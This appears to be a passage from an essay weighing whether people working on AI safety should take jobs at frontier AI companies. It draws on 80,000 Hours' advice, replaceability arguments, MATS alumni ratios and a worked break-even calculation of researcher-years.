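80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies speed up progress towards extremely powerful AI. Even a salesperson does so indirectly, by helping to bring in money that pays for larger models. In its view, people who train larger models on more data and computing power contribute most, and people who improve a model's design or training data may also contribute a lot. Engineers who refine a finished model or build applications contribute less directly, though a good product attracts investment. This ranking dates from 2024 and will be wrong for any company that now gets much of its progress from the later stages of training.

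One person adds very little to capabilities research. An adviser whom 80,000 Hours quotes anonymously pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more capabilities researcher would be an increase of one in 6,000. The adviser thought that what the researcher learned could benefit safety work far more than that, but said the argument doesn't excuse large companies or funders. A tiny share of a very large effect can still matter, though, so it has to be compared with the researcher's share of safety work, which is larger because the field is smaller.

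A capabilities researcher who understands the risks might also do some good. She could object to a reckless release, warn the public, resign in protest or go back to safety work with better skills. One commenter on the capacity-building essay thought such people would be more likely to change course when new evidence appeared. They might also use what they had learned about safety to make models more powerful, but the commenter guessed the overall effect was good.

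80,000 Hours treats this kind of influence as a bonus and advises against taking a job mainly for it. It expects that internal complaints and resignations often make no difference, and that they can backfire, for example if someone argues so badly for caution that colleagues decide the case for it is weak. It also says criticism usually has more effect when it comes from a high performer, and suggests that employees spend almost all their time doing their jobs well. This is awkward for a capabilities researcher, who would gain influence by speeding up the work she may object to. Her intention to return to safety work shouldn't count for much either, given how many university researchers stayed in industry.

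### Whether faster progress is worse

The argument for the fourth premise is that nobody yet knows how to make extremely powerful AI safe, and that the sooner it arrives, the less time researchers have to find out how and governments have to prepare. 80,000 Hours calls this argument very powerful but takes two objections seriously.

One objection is that slowing AI research could make later progress more sudden. Suppose researchers stopped improving their methods for three years while chipmakers kept making more and better chips. When research resumed, companies could use all the spare computing power, called a hardware overhang, at once, and models might improve in months as much as they otherwise would have in years. People would have little time to study models that resembled the dangerous ones but were still harmless. OpenAI has made a related argument, that releasing AI early and often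 gives society time to adapt. 80,000 Hours thinks Sam Altman undermined OpenAI's version by pursuing large ventures to increase the supply of computing power, although the general argument could still be right.

The overhang argument is weakest when AI companies are buying chips as fast as they can, because slower research would then leave few chips idle. It also depends on chip production continuing at the same pace even if AI research slows, which is doubtful if AI companies are the main customers.

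The other objection is that it matters which company develops powerful AI first. Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of a reckless rival. If the careful company finds a dangerous fault in testing, it can stop for up to six months to fix it before the rival catches up. An employee who helps extend the lead to seven months gives the company another month to fix such faults, even if she works on pre-training or sales.

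A careful company in the lead could also study the most capable models and publish what it learns about safety, or use them to find security holes before criminals do. If it warned that its own systems were dangerous, people would have reason to believe it. It could also set standards. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar policies within about a year. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. But a company can weaken a voluntary policy, and its rivals can then weaken theirs.

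The argument for boosting a careful company fails if its rival speeds up in response. Suppose the company's lead grows from six months to seven, and the rival then raises more money and catches up by a month. The lead is six months again, but both companies reach dangerous systems sooner. 80,000 Hours mentions this danger, but also says one company's growth may slow another down because they compete for the same chips, investors and staff. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

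The argument for helping a careful company take the lead also depends on there being one. Recruits at every company can tell themselves that theirs is the careful one, though at most one company can be in the lead. 80,000 Hours expects the companies to become more alike because they face the same commercial pressure. A careful company can also change after someone joins it. In autumn 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which controlled the company, fired Altman for alleged dishonesty. He returned after employees threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had fired him lost their seats. 80,000 Hours rewrote its advice in 2024 because the previous year's events had made it more concerned about working for frontier companies.

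Some people think nobody should do work that speeds up AI until there is a plan for making it safe, and many of them want a pause in AI development. They think a lead is valuable only if the company knows how to use it. If the remaining safety problems would take decades to solve, an extra month of lead is worth almost nothing, and the employee who helped gain it has only brought the danger closer. Someone who thinks a few months of testing could prevent a disaster will value that month highly. Much of the disagreement about frontier companies is about how hard it is to make AI safe.

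The two sides agree about particular jobs more than this suggests. 80,000 Hours accepts, as a rule of thumb, that people shouldn't take work that mainly speeds up progress towards extremely powerful AI. It makes an exception for companies whose leaders the applicant trusts, but both sides would still advise against most capabilities jobs at most companies. They disagree about capabilities jobs at whichever company seems most careful, and about safety jobs. 80,000 Hours thinks that people in safety jobs can reduce risk even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. An opponent can reply that safety staff make the company look more responsible and help it recruit.

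80,000 Hours writes that government institutes, nonprofits and universities now offer many more ways to reduce the risks of AI than they used to, without most of the disadvantages of a frontier company. That is a good reason for an experienced researcher with several offers to avoid frontier companies, but it doesn't apply to a fellow whom all those other employers have rejected.

### Replaceability

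Replaceability is the degree to which the next candidate would have done a job equally well. Frontier companies get so many applications that if a researcher turns down a place on a training team, the company will hire somebody else, and AI will advance at nearly the same speed. On this view, she can take the job with a clear conscience even if the work is slightly harmful.

80,000 Hours doesn't find this convincing. Companies choose imperfectly, but an offer is some evidence that she would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that companies are short of talent, so another qualified person probably means more work gets done. 80,000 Hours also thinks replaceability is usually too hard to estimate to deserve much weight, and that there is a strong common-sense case against doing something harmful yourself, even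 if someone else would do it anyway.

Suppose someone who could work on AI safety takes a job at OpenAI that would otherwise have gone to another candidate. That candidate takes a job at a smaller AI company instead, and the person that company would have hired goes to a startup. The effect on OpenAI may be small because the second candidate was nearly as good, but the AI industry ends up with roughly one more researcher than it would have had. This holds unless one of the displaced people leaves AI or the number of jobs is fixed.

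Safety work has the same kind of chain of replacements, but the number of junior safety posts is nearly fixed. If she turns down a junior post at a nonprofit, the next candidate takes it, and eventually someone who would otherwise have had no safety job gets one. Safety work therefore loses much less than one person's work. For a beginner, replaceability is a better reason to think that safety work can spare her than to think that her capabilities work does no harm. It is a weak reason to think either about a senior researcher whom neither side can easily replace.

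Morally, most people care who does harmful work even if it would happen anyway, though someone who judges actions only by their results would not. Selling cigarettes to children is one example. 80,000 Hours is wary of people who take a slightly harmful job now in order to do more good later, because the same reasoning can excuse nearly anything, but it declines to say that they are always wrong.

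### Training programmes that supply both sides

One commenter on the capacity-building essay was concerned that fellowships and similar programmes lead people into capabilities work. Another replied with a hypothetical example in which the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. If MATS then sends 500 people into each kind of work, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio falls to 7 to 1. The second commenter thought it was very pessimistic to assume that half of MATS fellows would go into capabilities work.

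This is reassuring only if the risk depends on the ratio alone. By that measure, a world with 100 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers is as safe as one with 100,000 and 10,000, although AI would probably advance much faster in the second.

The example also depends on each additional researcher adding less in the larger field. The 500 recruits make the safety field 50% larger and the capabilities field only 5% larger. This difference matters if progress depends on percentage growth, for example because more researchers have to share the same chips or end up trying the same ideas. If each new capabilities researcher added as much as the first ones did, the 500 would do far more damage than the change from 10 to 10.5 suggests.

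The result also depends on what the 1,000 people would have done without MATS. If they would all have gone into capabilities work, the ratio would have been 11 to 1, so MATS improved it more than the example suggests. If they would all have found safety work by themselves, it would have been 5 to 1, so MATS made it worse. Kidd (2023) argued in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical fellow was a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject and only 10% were undergraduates. He added that MATS paid fellows significantly less than an industry internship would, partly to discourage people who weren't interested in safety. Safety jobs are also scarce, so it's unlikely that all 1,000 would have found one without MATS.

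### Break-even ratios

If only the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers matters, one new safety researcher offsets ten new capabilities researchers in this invented example. Adding 5,000 capabilities researchers and 500 safety researchers brings the totals to 15,000 and 1,500, which is still 10 to 1.

Kidd made a similar estimate in 2023, that adding one typical MATS fellow to safety work mattered as much as adding 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers. He reasoned that safety had more easy discoveries left and that most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation". Even if each group of fellows produced one to five capabilities researchers, which he considered very unlikely, he expected the other fellows to do far more good.

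The 2026 commenter who gave the alumni ratio of 8 safety researchers to 1 capabilities researcher thought the break-even ratio for new researchers was closer to 1 to 100, and added that 1 to 10 "isn't crazy". They wrote that they "now" thought so, which suggests a revision of Kidd's earlier figure, perhaps by Kidd himself. At 1 to 100, one safety researcher makes up for a hundred capabilities researchers. The MATS alumni ratio is 80 times better than break-even if the right figure is 1 to 10, and 800 times better if it is 1 to 100.

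These margins are so large that the conclusion depends almost entirely on the break-even ratio and hardly at all on the alumni data. At 1 to 10, a fellowship could send ten of every eleven fellows into capabilities work and still break even. People at MATS estimated the ratio by intuition, and MATS has an obvious interest in a favourable one. Both estimates are also for the typical capabilities researcher. Kidd's reason for a low value, that most such researchers do pointless things, doesn't apply to a fellow who joins the pre-training team of a frontier company.

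Another objection is that some safety work speeds up capabilities too. The usual example is training on human feedback, which 80,000 Hours accepts has arguably sped up the field. It still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall, but says it is very controversial which research does. A commenter in the 2026 discussion went further, saying that some methods control today's models but will stop working on much more powerful ones. If those methods mainly help companies build and sell better models, the commenter argued, the people who develop them belong on the capabilities side of the ratio. Classifying these people therefore depends on judging which methods will keep working.

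The harm looks much larger if it includes the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which the MATS commenter attributed, loosely speaking, to earlier efforts to recruit people to work on AI risk. Counting those companies, the commenter thought such efforts had probably done much more harm than good so far. Habryka considered this plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts harms this broadly should also count benefits broadly, including the existence of a group known for having worried about AI early and for unselfish reasons. Another participant thought that without that group the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding, and expected future recruits to speed up AI much less than the early ones did because so much money now goes into the industry anyway.

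Habryka would judge each programme by whether it mostly puts people where their incentives favour building more powerful AI or where their incentives favour helping others understand what is happening. This looks more useful than an average for the whole field, because a fellowship that places its alumni in nonprofits and one that places them in companies could have the same number of fellows in safety work but very different effects.

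### One calculation

A simple calculation can replace the intuitive ratios with stated assumptions. Suppose there are still 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and dangerous AI is five years away at the present pace. Suppose also that 10% more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by only 3%, because all the researchers would have to share the same chips, and that faster progress does harm only by leaving safety researchers less time.

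Adding one capabilities researcher increases the total by 0.01%, which speeds up progress by 0.003%. Dangerous AI then arrives about 80 minutes sooner. The 1,000 safety researchers each lose 80 minutes, which totals 0.15 years of work. Adding one safety researcher provides five more years of work, enough to offset about 33 additional capabilities researchers.

The break-even ratio depends on the assumption about speed but not on the five-year assumption, since a longer wait increases both numbers by the same proportion. If 10% more researchers sped up progress by 10%, the ratio would be 1 to 10, as in the example with invented numbers. If they sped it up by only 1%, it would be 1 to 100.

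The same numbers give the harm when one person drifts, in years of safety work lost. The first row assumes she is average at both jobs and that all five premises hold. Each other row changes one premise.

| Assumption | Her own safety work | Time lost by other safety researchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five premises hold | 5.00 | 0.15 | 5.15 |
| 1. The nonprofit hires someone 90% as good | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
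| 2. Her safety work would have been useless | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3. Her new work doesn't speed up AI | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 4. Faster progress does no harm | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 5. Otherwise the company hires someone 90% as good, who would not have worked on AI elsewhere | 5.00 | 0.02 | 5.02 |

The second premise affects the answer most, closely followed by the first. If her safety work would have been useless, or if she would never have found a safety job, 97% of the harm disappears. Rejecting any of the three premises about capabilities removes at most 3%. So for a typical researcher, whether safety work loses something it can't replace matters much more than the arguments about racing, overhangs and careful companies.

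That result could change if either of two assumptions is wrong. Time may be worth more than the safety research done in it, because governments and the public also need time to prepare. If faster progress does ten times as much harm as assumed, the speed-up is equivalent to a loss of 1.5 years, and the break-even ratio falls to about 1 to 3. The calculation also assumes that safety work has no effect on capabilities. If a safety researcher's method speeds up AI as much as 33 average capabilities researchers do, it cancels out her contribution to safety, and the early researchers on human feedback may have sped up AI by that much or more.

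Some people also affect AI progress far more than the average. A researcher who speeds up AI a hundred times as much as the average would set safety work back by 15 researcher-years, three times what an average safety researcher contributes in five years. Among alumni, safety researchers outnumber capabilities researchers 8 to 1. Eight safety researchers contribute 40 years of work, so one capabilities researcher would have to speed up AI about 270 times as much as the average to cancel that out. If others could have filled the eight safety posts 90% as well, 27 times would be enough. Few fellows will ever have that much influence, but someone who leads a company's largest training runs might, and frontier companies pay most for people like that.
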